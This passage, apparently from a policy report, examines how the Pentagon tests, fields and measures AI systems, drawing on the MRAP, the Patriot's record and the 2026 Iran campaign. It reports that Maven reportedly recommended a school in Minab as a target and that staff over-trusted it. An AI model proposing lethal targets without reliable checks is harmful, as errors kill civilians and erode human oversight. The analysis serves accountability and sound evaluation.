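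The Responsible AI Division, which should help them, has seven vacancies among the ten posts that a 2023 memo authorized, which include an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that the vacancies are unlikely to be filled while the AI office restructures. The division's main forum, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work took priority, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council might have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was trying to build its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others did.

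Some obstacles were more practical. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools did not run on classified networks, where much of the riskier work happens. The Air Force said it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

The council has met again since August 2025 but still has no written duties or schedule. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO set no completion date and lists both as open.

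### Whether testing causes delay

Hegseth's case against test rules assumes that testing delays programs. Earlier studies of weapons programs offer little support for this. The test office's annual report for 2011 described a review of 67 programs that had fallen behind schedule. Difficulties in running the tests had delayed only a few. Far more were late because testing had revealed faults that engineers had to fix. *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, found few serious disputes between the test office and the services, and only limited cost increases and delays.

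The auditors' agreement is valuable because the test office, whose staff Hegseth cut by about half in 2025, was not a neutral judge of its own effect on schedules. It is also unclear what counts as a delay caused by testing. When a test finds a fault that takes a year to repair, a program manager may well blame testing for the delay, even though the fault was already there and the troops would have found it without the test. This happened in 1942, when submarine crews found the faults in the bureau's torpedoes by firing them at armed ships.

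These studies don't fully apply to AI, however, so advocates of speed could be right about chatbots even if they are wrong about fighter jets. A two-month operational test adds little to a weapons program that takes 12 years, but it is twice as long as the entire schedule for a new model. A commander waiting for a better translation tool has a fair complaint if the test lasts longer than the model's useful life.

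Much of the delay comes from testing late and all at once. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test repeatedly as the product develops, and use digital models of the system to supplement field trials. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in that report, partly agreed with five and rejected one. An early tester at Newport might have asked how anyone knew the recorder was right, and could have checked it with a few nets.

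### Matching tests to the harm a failure would do

How much testing is sensible depends on how often people will use a system and how many failures they can tolerate. An office that asks a chatbot for 10,000 drafts a month might accept 100 bad ones if staff read each draft before it goes out. Ruling out a failure rate above that 1 in 100 takes 300 clean trials. Operation Epic Fury, by contrast, involved strikes on more than 13,000 targets. If every strike had depended on software that misidentified one target in 1,000, about 13 strikes would have hit the wrong target. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 13,000 would take about 39,000 clean trials. No team is likely to run that many realistic trials, so part of the protection has to come from people who check each target and from limits on where the software is used.

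General-purpose models complicate this approach because the harm they can cause depends on the job as well as the model. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to produce and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. Models of the same kind also summarize meetings. One round of testing for both jobs would be too much for meeting summaries or too little for targeting.

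People may also be tempted to choose the most convenient risk level. A project leader who wants to move up a speed ranking can describe a targeting aid as "decision support" and ask for the lighter test. English ambulance services could similarly decide which emergencies to label life-threatening, and their decisions differed widely from one another. Someone outside the project should therefore assign the level and review it whenever people start using the system for something new.

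Two sets of official standards may eventually settle some of this. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon and the head of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for AI, with the Pentagon working through the director of the National Security Agency. The deadline has passed with no public sign of the methods, but the agencies may have met it. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", after a review, and some of the methods may be classified. Trump also asked for a plan that would include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

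Congress has set a slower schedule. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to form a team, under the head of the AI office, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. It is not publicly known whether the team exists. The framework is due on 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this timetable will fall behind the technology, since companies release new models many times a year. They also sympathize with the team, because Congress sometimes sets agencies impossible deadlines.

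The act directs the team to base the level of assessment on the risk of the final use, which fits the argument for testing by consequence. But it defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon. GenAI.mil far exceeds that threshold, while a program that helps 40 officers choose targets falls below it, even though one of its errors could kill people. It is unclear whether the framework will apply to such a program at all. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Congress could close this gap by also defining as major any system whose failure could kill someone.

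## Deciding to field, limit or withdraw a system

Test results seldom settle whether to field a system, because troops may be safer with a flawed one now than with a better one next year. A strong example is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected truck, or MRAP, which the Pentagon began rushing to Iraq in 2007. Its V-shaped hull deflected blasts from below, while the flat-bottomed Humvee took their full force.

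### The MRAP program

In February 2005, Marine commanders urgently requested 1,169 MRAPs, armored vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Marine Corps decided that Humvees with extra armor would do, and the commanders kept requesting MRAPs for another 18 months, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). Defense News' *30 Years MRAP Rapid Acquisition Success* (2016), drawing on Defense Secretary Robert Gates's memoir, recounts that he was surprised to learn bureaucracy had already blocked several attempts to buy them. In May 2007 he made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and the planned purchase grew to 15,838 vehicles.

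The Pentagon normally finishes testing a vehicle before it issues any. This time it tested, bought and issued the trucks at the same time. It signed contracts with nine companies and ordered four trucks from each. One company could not deliver in time, and another's trucks did not meet the minimum requirements. Five of the remaining seven received orders for 395 trucks in total. Engineers concentrated on crew protection, and most of the trucks passed the first round of blast tests. The Pentagon ordered thousands of trucks before operational tests began in October 2007 and thousands more before the tests ended in June 2008.

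Some faults therefore reached the troops. GAO reported shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's trucks, and some of these shortcomings affected whether a truck suited a given mission. In the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, the test office judged that all six models protected their crews against the expected threats but that two were unsuitable for operations, mainly because they broke down too often. The makers of those two had orders for about 2,800 trucks. Another 110 trucks, from two other companies, had so many problems that no combat unit received them. At the price of $600,000 each given in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, those 110 trucks cost about $66 million, in a program of more than $22 billion.

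Waiting would have done more harm. By mid-2008 troops had about 6,600 MRAP trucks, and under the usual sequence they would have had none. But the longest delay came before the tests, in the two years between the commanders' request and the decision to start production. The program is therefore stronger evidence against slow decisions than against testing.

### How many lives the trucks saved

In 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, said that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in a Humvee (Breaking Defense, 2012). The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) gives officials' casualty rates as 6% for the MRAP and 22% for the armored Humvee. If the Humvee rate is even roughly right, most people in a Humvee already survived, so troops in an MRAP could not have been 14 times more likely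 to survive. Carter presumably meant that troops in a Humvee were 14 times more likely to die.

Estimates of the total number of lives saved were even less stable. In 2011 the military credited the trucks with saving as many as 40,000 lives, several times the number of Americans who had died in both wars. A year later it put the figure for Afghanistan at just over 2,000, according to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*.

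Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) found no large reduction in deaths when Army units replaced medium vehicles, such as armored Humvees, with heavy ones like the MRAP. Their paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, used restricted Army data to compare units' losses as their vehicles changed. Replacing light vehicles with medium ones did save lives, at what they considered a reasonable cost. For infantry units, they later wrote, the Army saved one life for every seven medium vehicles it bought.

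Officials counted casualties per attack, while Rohlfs and Sullivan counted all of a unit's casualties, including those on foot. A safer truck could leave a unit's total almost unchanged if most of its soldiers died outside vehicles, or if its commander sent it on more dangerous missions. But the drop from 22% to 6% is so large that attacks on vehicles would have had to rise almost fourfold to keep casualties in them level. A critic also objected that the economists had not considered how each soldier died or whether a vehicle was involved. The trucks very probably protected the people inside them, but the number of lives they saved remains uncertain.

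The distinction between error rate and total errors also applies to AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If the new tools cut the error rate per target to a tenth, processing 50 times as many targets would still produce five times as many errors.

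### Where the case for speed carries over

Speed was a good choice for the MRAP because the Pentagon knew the threat, the design was mature, most failures were easy to see, and each month of delay led to more deaths. AI systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | MRAP | Office chatbot | Planning aid | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threat or task | Yes, roadside bombs | Partly; staff use it for anything | Partly; the enemy reacts to plans | Partly; the enemy tries to deceive it |
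| Mature design | Yes, companies already made such trucks | Partly; models change every few months | Seldom | Seldom, apart from some defensive systems |
| Visible failures | Mostly; a broken truck stops | Only if the user checks | Seldom; nobody sees how another plan would have gone | Sometimes; the strike may destroy the evidence |
| High cost of delay | Yes | Low | Varies with the operation | High in a major war |

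A chatbot meets few of the conditions well, but an office can still field it quickly because its mistakes usually do little harm. A planning aid is riskier than it looks because staff may not recognize its mistakes. If it recommends a poor supply route and the convoy arrives late, they may blame the weather. A commander can reduce the risk by limiting the aid to plans that a second officer also prepares independently, until the staff know where it goes wrong.

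The choice is hardest for autonomous weapons, because the need is urgent and the technology is immature. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that finds its own target would be very valuable in a war like Ukraine's. But Steckler reports that the best object detectors small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Drones also have trouble distinguishing a working enemy vehicle from a wreck, or a fighter from a civilian.

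Defenses against drones come closest to the MRAP. The threat is familiar, and operators usually find out when the system misses a drone. A Pentagon spokesperson made much the same argument in October, saying that the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). But shooting at the wrong aircraft could be disastrous, so testers should first check whether the system identifies aircraft correctly, as the MRAP's testers first checked crew protection.

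### Funding what people use

Fielding a system early is safer if someone will withdraw it when it fails. But under the January strategy, decisions to retire AI systems or continue funding them are supposed to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth set no failure rate at which an office must limit or withdraw a system. A defense secretary can still cancel a system for poor performance, as Caspar Weinberger did with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985, but routine decisions are supposed to follow the two metrics.

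Large organizations often keep paying for software that hardly anyone opens, and an advantage of the rule is that usage figures make this easy to detect. A similar rule might have stopped the Army's headset program before it put thousands of headsets into storage. The drawbacks described below are predictions, because no public record shows the Pentagon funding or retiring a particular AI system under the rule.

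A popular but unreliable tool would probably stay in service. Suppose an assistant saves each of 10,000 officers 20 minutes a day by summarizing intelligence reports, but omits an important warning from one summary in 200. The officers notice the saved time every day and may never learn about the missing warnings. Usage stays high, and the office can report the saved time as mission impact.

A safeguard that seldom acts could lose its funding. Suppose a program blocks a strike when the target matches a list of hospitals and schools, and one in 1,000 proposed targets matches the list. In a quarter with 500 proposed targets, the program has a 61% chance of blocking nothing (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A budget reviewer would then see three months of spending with no result. The office could protect the program by planting protected sites among the targets in exercises and reporting how many it caught.

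A unit that reports faults could also lower its own score. If it suspends a faulty tool for two weeks of a 13-week quarter, it loses about 15% of its usage, while a unit that keeps quiet about the same fault and keeps using the tool loses none. Steckler recommends discarding failures quickly and giving feedback that rewards candor. A simple step toward this would be to exclude the weeks of a justified suspension from the usage calculation.

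Some evidence suggests that safety work has no metric of its own. The Pentagon had planned to finish 76% of the tasks in its Responsible AI plan by the end of fiscal year 2025, and was still about 21 percentage points short the following April. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that GAO also found that the AI office counted completed tasks but had no metrics for Responsible AI itself. If funding depends on metrics, it will be hard to show the value of a program that makes a system more reliable.

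### Approving an autonomous weapon

For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon has a separate approval process that doesn't depend on usage. It is set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Hicks signed in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

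Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who now holds the research and engineering post, also receives the monthly speed metrics and runs the Barrier Removal Board. Some weapons are exempt, including those that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

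The 2023 revision mostly clarified the process. According to Breaking Defense, it added a flowchart and a working group to help program managers through the reviews but set no major new limits on what they could build.

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and reviewed every year after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). No updated version had become public by early December, so any changes remain unknown outside the Pentagon. A week after Trump's order, before the new version existed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment.

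Clearer definitions could improve safety as much as stricter reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Currently, a planning aid that proposes targets for a person to approve generally does not go through senior review.

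That exemption makes sense if the person has time to think. Suppose ten officers, each working a 12-hour shift, had to approve 5,000 targets a day between them. They would have less than 90 seconds for each one. Their approval would still satisfy the definition, but it would offer much less protection than if they had only 100 targets to review.

### Releasing a system in stages

An office can field a system in stages instead of holding it back or giving it to everyone at once. The MRAP program's orders grew from four trucks per company to 395 and then to thousands. An office can expand software the same way, with the limits at which it will stop written down before the first user logs in.

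Suppose 1,000 drone crews use a program that labels vehicles as military or civilian, and each crew handles 15 vehicles a week. The vendor delivers a new version. The office will accept a wrong label on 1 vehicle in 100 but not on 3 in 100. In the first stage, analysts check every label before anyone acts on it. In the second stage, they check a random sample of 1,000 labels.

| Stage | Crews | Labels checked | Stop at | Chance of stopping a good version (1% wrong) | Chance of passing a bad version (3% wrong) |
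|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 20 | 300 | 7th error | 3% | 20% |
| Second week | 200 | 1,000 | 18th error | 1% | Under 1% |

The first stage misses a fifth of the bad versions, but the second catches nearly all of those. If the office gave a bad version to every crew at once, the crews would see about 450 wrong labels in the first week. A version that fails the first stage has produced seven, all of which an analyst caught. The two stages take two weeks plus checking time, which could fit even a 30-day schedule if installation and security checks leave room.

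The office should expand the release only if the count stays below the limit and the first crews have used the program in the conditions that matter, such as night and smoke. It is better to choose those crews at random, because volunteers may be unusually skilled. The office should pause the release at any stage after a single event that endangers civilians or friendly troops, even if the count is below the limit.

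After full release, the office could check another 1,000 labels each month with the same limit of 18. A good version would then trip the limit by chance about once every six years, so the office should respond to an alarm by pausing the program and investigating rather than retiring it automatically. It may then restrict the program, for example to daylight, while the vendor repairs it.

Any crew commander should be able to switch the program off locally without asking permission, and a named official whose performance rating doesn't depend on its release should have the authority to stop it everywhere. If stopping the program requires a meeting, people will tend to keep using it. Restarting it should require a written reason.

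The office also needs to be able to return to the earlier version, which means keeping it installed, or at least under contract, and making sure it can still read the current data. Crews should practice the switch, including at bases with poor connections. A vendor that retires old models soon after releasing new ones could make the switch impossible, so the contract should keep the earlier version available for, say, 90 days. Software is easier to roll back than the MRAP, since the Pentagon could not restore thousands of trucks to an earlier design overnight. But without a working earlier version, crews will have to do the job by hand when the new one fails, and they need enough practice to do it.

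## Measuring performance once a system is in use

An office that has promised to stop a system at its 18th error must be able to identify errors, but in combat the evidence often burns up or falls into the sea. The US Army had this problem in 1991 with the Patriot, the first system to defend against ballistic missiles in a war. Estimates of its success rate over the same six weeks of fighting ranged from zero to 96%.

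### The Patriot in 1991

The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile, and engineers adapted it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. It would have scored very well on any adoption metric. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had three missiles of the most capable type. By the end of January, it had about 600 in the Gulf region (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee). Engineers took less than a week to change the software so that the Patriot could engage Iraq's modified Scuds, which flew faster than the Soviet missiles it was built to stop.

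On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush said "Patriot is 41 for 42" in a speech at the factory of Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer, according to the Stettler Independent's *I bought their Patriot story*. The Army's reported success rate then fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), who had served on an American Physical Society panel, traced these revisions in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. The 59% figure meant 26 successes against the roughly 44 Scuds that Patriot batteries had fired at.

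Part of the decline came from changes in what counted as a success. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) explains that during the war, an "intercept" meant that a Patriot had come within lethal range of a Scud and its fuse had gone off. A Scud could be "intercepted" and still hit a city. The crews' screens also showed a probable kill when a Patriot exploded near the point where the computer expected its target, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the Patriot was likely to destroy a warhead. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* adds that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots went after debris or false targets, because the Scuds tended to break up as they fell.

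After the Gulf War, the Army's project manager counted a Patriot engagement as a success if it destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it outside the protected area. Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Both definitions are defensible. Diverting a warhead by a few miles can protect an air base in the desert, but there is little empty ground around Tel Aviv, so a diverted warhead could still hit people there.

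Missing data accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Patriot units usually ran without data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. Operators could print some of the data by pressing a button but did not do so routinely. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer spent 5 days in February and 19 in March inspecting impact sites, and covered about a third of the engagements. People had often filled in the craters and removed the debris before the engineer arrived. Davis found that the engineer's draft report assumed a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had never looked for damage.

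That assumption can produce a high score for a weapon that fails every time. Suppose Patriots engage 30 Scuds and destroy none of the warheads. Inspectors visit ten impact sites and find damage at all ten. If the scorers count the other 20 Scuds as kills, the reported success rate is 67%.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), a later report with the same title as Davis's testimony, reviewed the cases in which the Army was most confident. It found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. In another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

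| Standard | Scuds, out of about 44 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the Army's final count | 26 | 59% |
| Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence | 11 | 25% |
| Warhead kills for which GAO found strong evidence | 4 | 9% |

The 9% is the share of Patriot engagements with good evidence of success, though people sometimes quote it as the system's success rate. The true rate could have been higher, and GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data to determine it.

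Davis also criticized the Army's assessment for omitting the total number of Patriots fired, which the deputy project manager thought irrelevant to effectiveness. But even if all 26 successes were real, the Army fired about six missiles for each one, which matters to a commander running short of them.

### What the television cameras recorded

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used this footage to look for misses. A news camera takes 30 frames a second, and at the height of most first intercepts a Scud traveled about 70 meters between frames. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 meters of a warhead to destroy it, so the footage was too coarse to confirm a hit, but it could reveal a large miss.

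Lewis and Postol, who worked at MIT, measured misses in units of the distance a Scud moved between video frames. They recorded a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three of these lengths from the Scud. The Patriot might have exploded at any moment between two frames, which could account for one length, but the other two still put the explosion about 140 meters away. Of 32 attempts, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Lewis and Postol followed the Scud down where the tape allowed and treated a flash on the ground as an exploding warhead. Including some less complete tapes, they eventually scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one uncertain case and no destroyed warheads.

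Their critics included experts in universities, industry and government, who objected in GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) that the tapes lacked depth, that news cameras were too slow, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that even a successful Patriot would nearly always appear to explode behind its target, and thought the flashes on the ground might come from burning fuel or the force of impact. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Zimmerman and Raytheon engineers complain that the pair's criteria "virtually guarantee" a score of 100% failure.

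Sullivan and colleagues found most of the objections weak. They agreed that nobody could measure an exact miss distance from the tapes, but thought this didn't matter when the miss was so large. Fuel tanks fall much more slowly than warheads. In the one filmed case where searchers recovered an unexploded warhead, the tape showed no flash. However, the panel did not take its own measurements from the tapes, and one of its six members doubted that the bright object in them was always the warhead.

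The two counts cannot both be right. The Army reported 18 failures among all 44 Scuds, while Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 among roughly two-thirds of them. The evidence favors a very low success rate, though probably nobody will ever establish the exact figure. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to compare the tapes with the Army's classified records, but the Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little.

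### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than in 1991. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and other sensors confirmed eight of the kills. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, rated the ninth a probable success. These Iraqi missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up, but the evidence of the Patriot's success was far better.

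Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. One battery mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and another mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A count of intercepts would have left out both errors, or even included them as hits.

How bad this record looks depends on whether the friendly aircraft shot down are counted per flight or per target. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriots shot down two of them, or one for every 20,500 flights. But in the board's account Patriots fired at only 11 targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so nearly one target in five was friendly. A pilot needs the rate per flight to judge the danger of flying, but a commander deciding whether to let a battery fire automatically should look at the rate per target.

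The board blamed a combination of failures. The system for identifying friendly aircraft by radio worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also received too little information from other radars. Finally, the Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators "to trust the system's software". This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly, but not for a month with over 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile.

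Years of training for missile attacks had also weakened the operators' ability to follow everything else in the sky. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of these skills "have atrophied". The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new displays, software and training. Merely requiring a person to approve each shot would not have helped much if that person had learned to agree with the computer.

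### Maven in Iran

Officials have described the Maven Smart System's part in the 2026 campaign against Iran mostly by its throughput, the amount of work a system handles in a given time. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They reached 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry, however, describe the first day's 1,000 as targets that Maven proposed. Comparing the number proposed with the number struck would help show how often officers rejected a proposal.

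The Pentagon also reported that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next and that the system once used about 20 billion tokens in a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. But it declined to give specific examples of the results. Tech Brew reported that about 20 people could apparently do targeting work that took 2,000 analysts in 2003. Even if true, this figure measures labor saved and, like the strike count, doesn't show whether the targets were right.

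Despite its pace, the campaign did not bring victory. Almost nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Feldstein was criticizing the leaders' strategy, and former officials said the software had largely performed as programmed.

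The best-documented error is the strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that Maven recommended it as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand.

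Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had not published its review by late October. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike. If the sources are right, the mistake began with an old record, which could have happened before AI, and then passed through a process that took minutes instead of hours. The day's total of targets struck presumably includes the school.

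*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing feared people cannot verify targets as quickly as AI proposes them. Review time depends on how many people were checking and how much they had prepared in advance, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long each review took. The Pentagon could settle much of this argument by publishing the median review time and the share of targets reviewed in under, say, two minutes.

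There is also some evidence from earlier use of Maven in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, and the number of strikes rose sharply.

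Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. Since Minab, Central Command has acted on a similar idea by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software that compared every old record with recent satellite images might well have detected a school. Testing this requires a comparison with people working without the software.

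Such a comparison is possible in peacetime. Two groups of officers could review the same archived targets, one with Maven and one without, with known schools and clinics included among them. Suppose officers wrongly approve 2% of these protected sites without the software and 1% with it. Each group would need to review about 2,300 protected sites to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 15 minutes per site, that would take nearly 600 hours per group, or a week's work for 15 officers. Reviewing the real targets mixed in would take additional time. The exercise would not reproduce the fatigue and pressure of a campaign, but it would give the Pentagon an error rate to report alongside its strike counts.

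### Claims of time saved

According to Rogelberg, Michael said that AI could draft a Pentagon report to Congress in five hours, when it would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time employees.

Michael did not present the numbers, 200 hours and five hours, as measurements of comparable reports, and it's unclear whether the five hours include checking. If staff spent another 60 hours tracing figures and correcting invented references, the total would be 65 hours. That would still be a large saving, but the report would take about a third of the original time rather than a fortieth. Glassman, Michael's colleague, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to produce its best report in five years, which may be true but was the team's own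 judgment of one report.

People can misjudge even whether AI has saved them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 programmers list 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

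The measured slowdown is now out of date. The programmers mostly used models from early 2025, far weaker than today's, and they knew their own code so well that they had less to gain than a newcomer. The trial was also small, so the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%. But the finding about self-reports doesn't depend on the model. In a survey, these programmers would have rated the tool a clear success even though it was slowing them down.

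METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although the uncertainty range for each figure included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers had refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore likely to be missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

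AI's effect at the Pentagon becomes harder to measure as adoption spreads, because fewer non-users are left for comparison. The Navy has already made GenAI.mil mandatory, which removes an obvious comparison group. The easiest time to measure a new tool is during its release. If an office can supply only 50 of 100 units in the first month, it can choose those 50 by lot and compare their work with that of the other 50. This doesn't delay the release, and the office learns whether the tool saves time before everyone depends on it.

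### Recording near misses

Serious failures may be too rare to show whether a system is becoming more dangerous, so a sound measure also counts near misses, meaning errors that someone caught or that happened to do no harm. The Patriot's record includes a missed chance to learn from such a warning. In February 1991, the Army learned from Israeli data that the Patriot's tracking lost accuracy the longer the system ran. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that two weeks later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had run for over 100 hours looked for a Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

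The other warning came in 2003, between the two shootdowns. A Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter as a target, and the pilot, believing an enemy battery was about to fire, attacked the radar, though nobody died. The second shootdown, about a week later, killed the F/A-18's pilot.

For targeting software, a near miss might be a recommended school that an officer recognized and rejected. Such catches should be measured per 1,000 recommendations. A fall in the rate could mean either that the software has improved or that officers have stopped checking. Exercises that plant such sites among the recommendations help to distinguish the two. If officers catch 95% of the planted sites one month and 70% a few months later, a drop in real catches over the same period suggests that officers are missing more errors.

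People will report their own near misses only if doing so won't end their careers. American aviation officials learned this after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Because the Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, it then arranged for NASA, which cannot, to collect confidential reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

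Under a similar arrangement for military AI, an officer who approved a bad target that someone else caught in time could report the mistake without the report going to the superior who writes the officer's evaluation. The reports would not produce a reliable error rate, since some units would report more than others. But Central Command could have learned from them which old records were putting schools on its target lists, though someone would still have needed the time and authority to correct those records.

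## Reporting progress up the chain of command

An honest report from the field can still mislead a defense secretary, because staff at each level combine it with other reports and leave out detail. In the Vietnam War, the US military reduced well over 100,000 judgments a month to one percentage, the share of South Vietnam's population living in "relatively secure" places. The underlying records survive, so researchers have tested how much the percentage meant.

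### How 18 indicators became one percentage

The Pentagon introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967 to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. An earlier joint system with the South Vietnamese had dealt mainly with military security, while the new one also covered schools, clinics and local government. The files described in the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System Files* hold monthly records for more than 12,000 hamlets, the settlements that made up villages.

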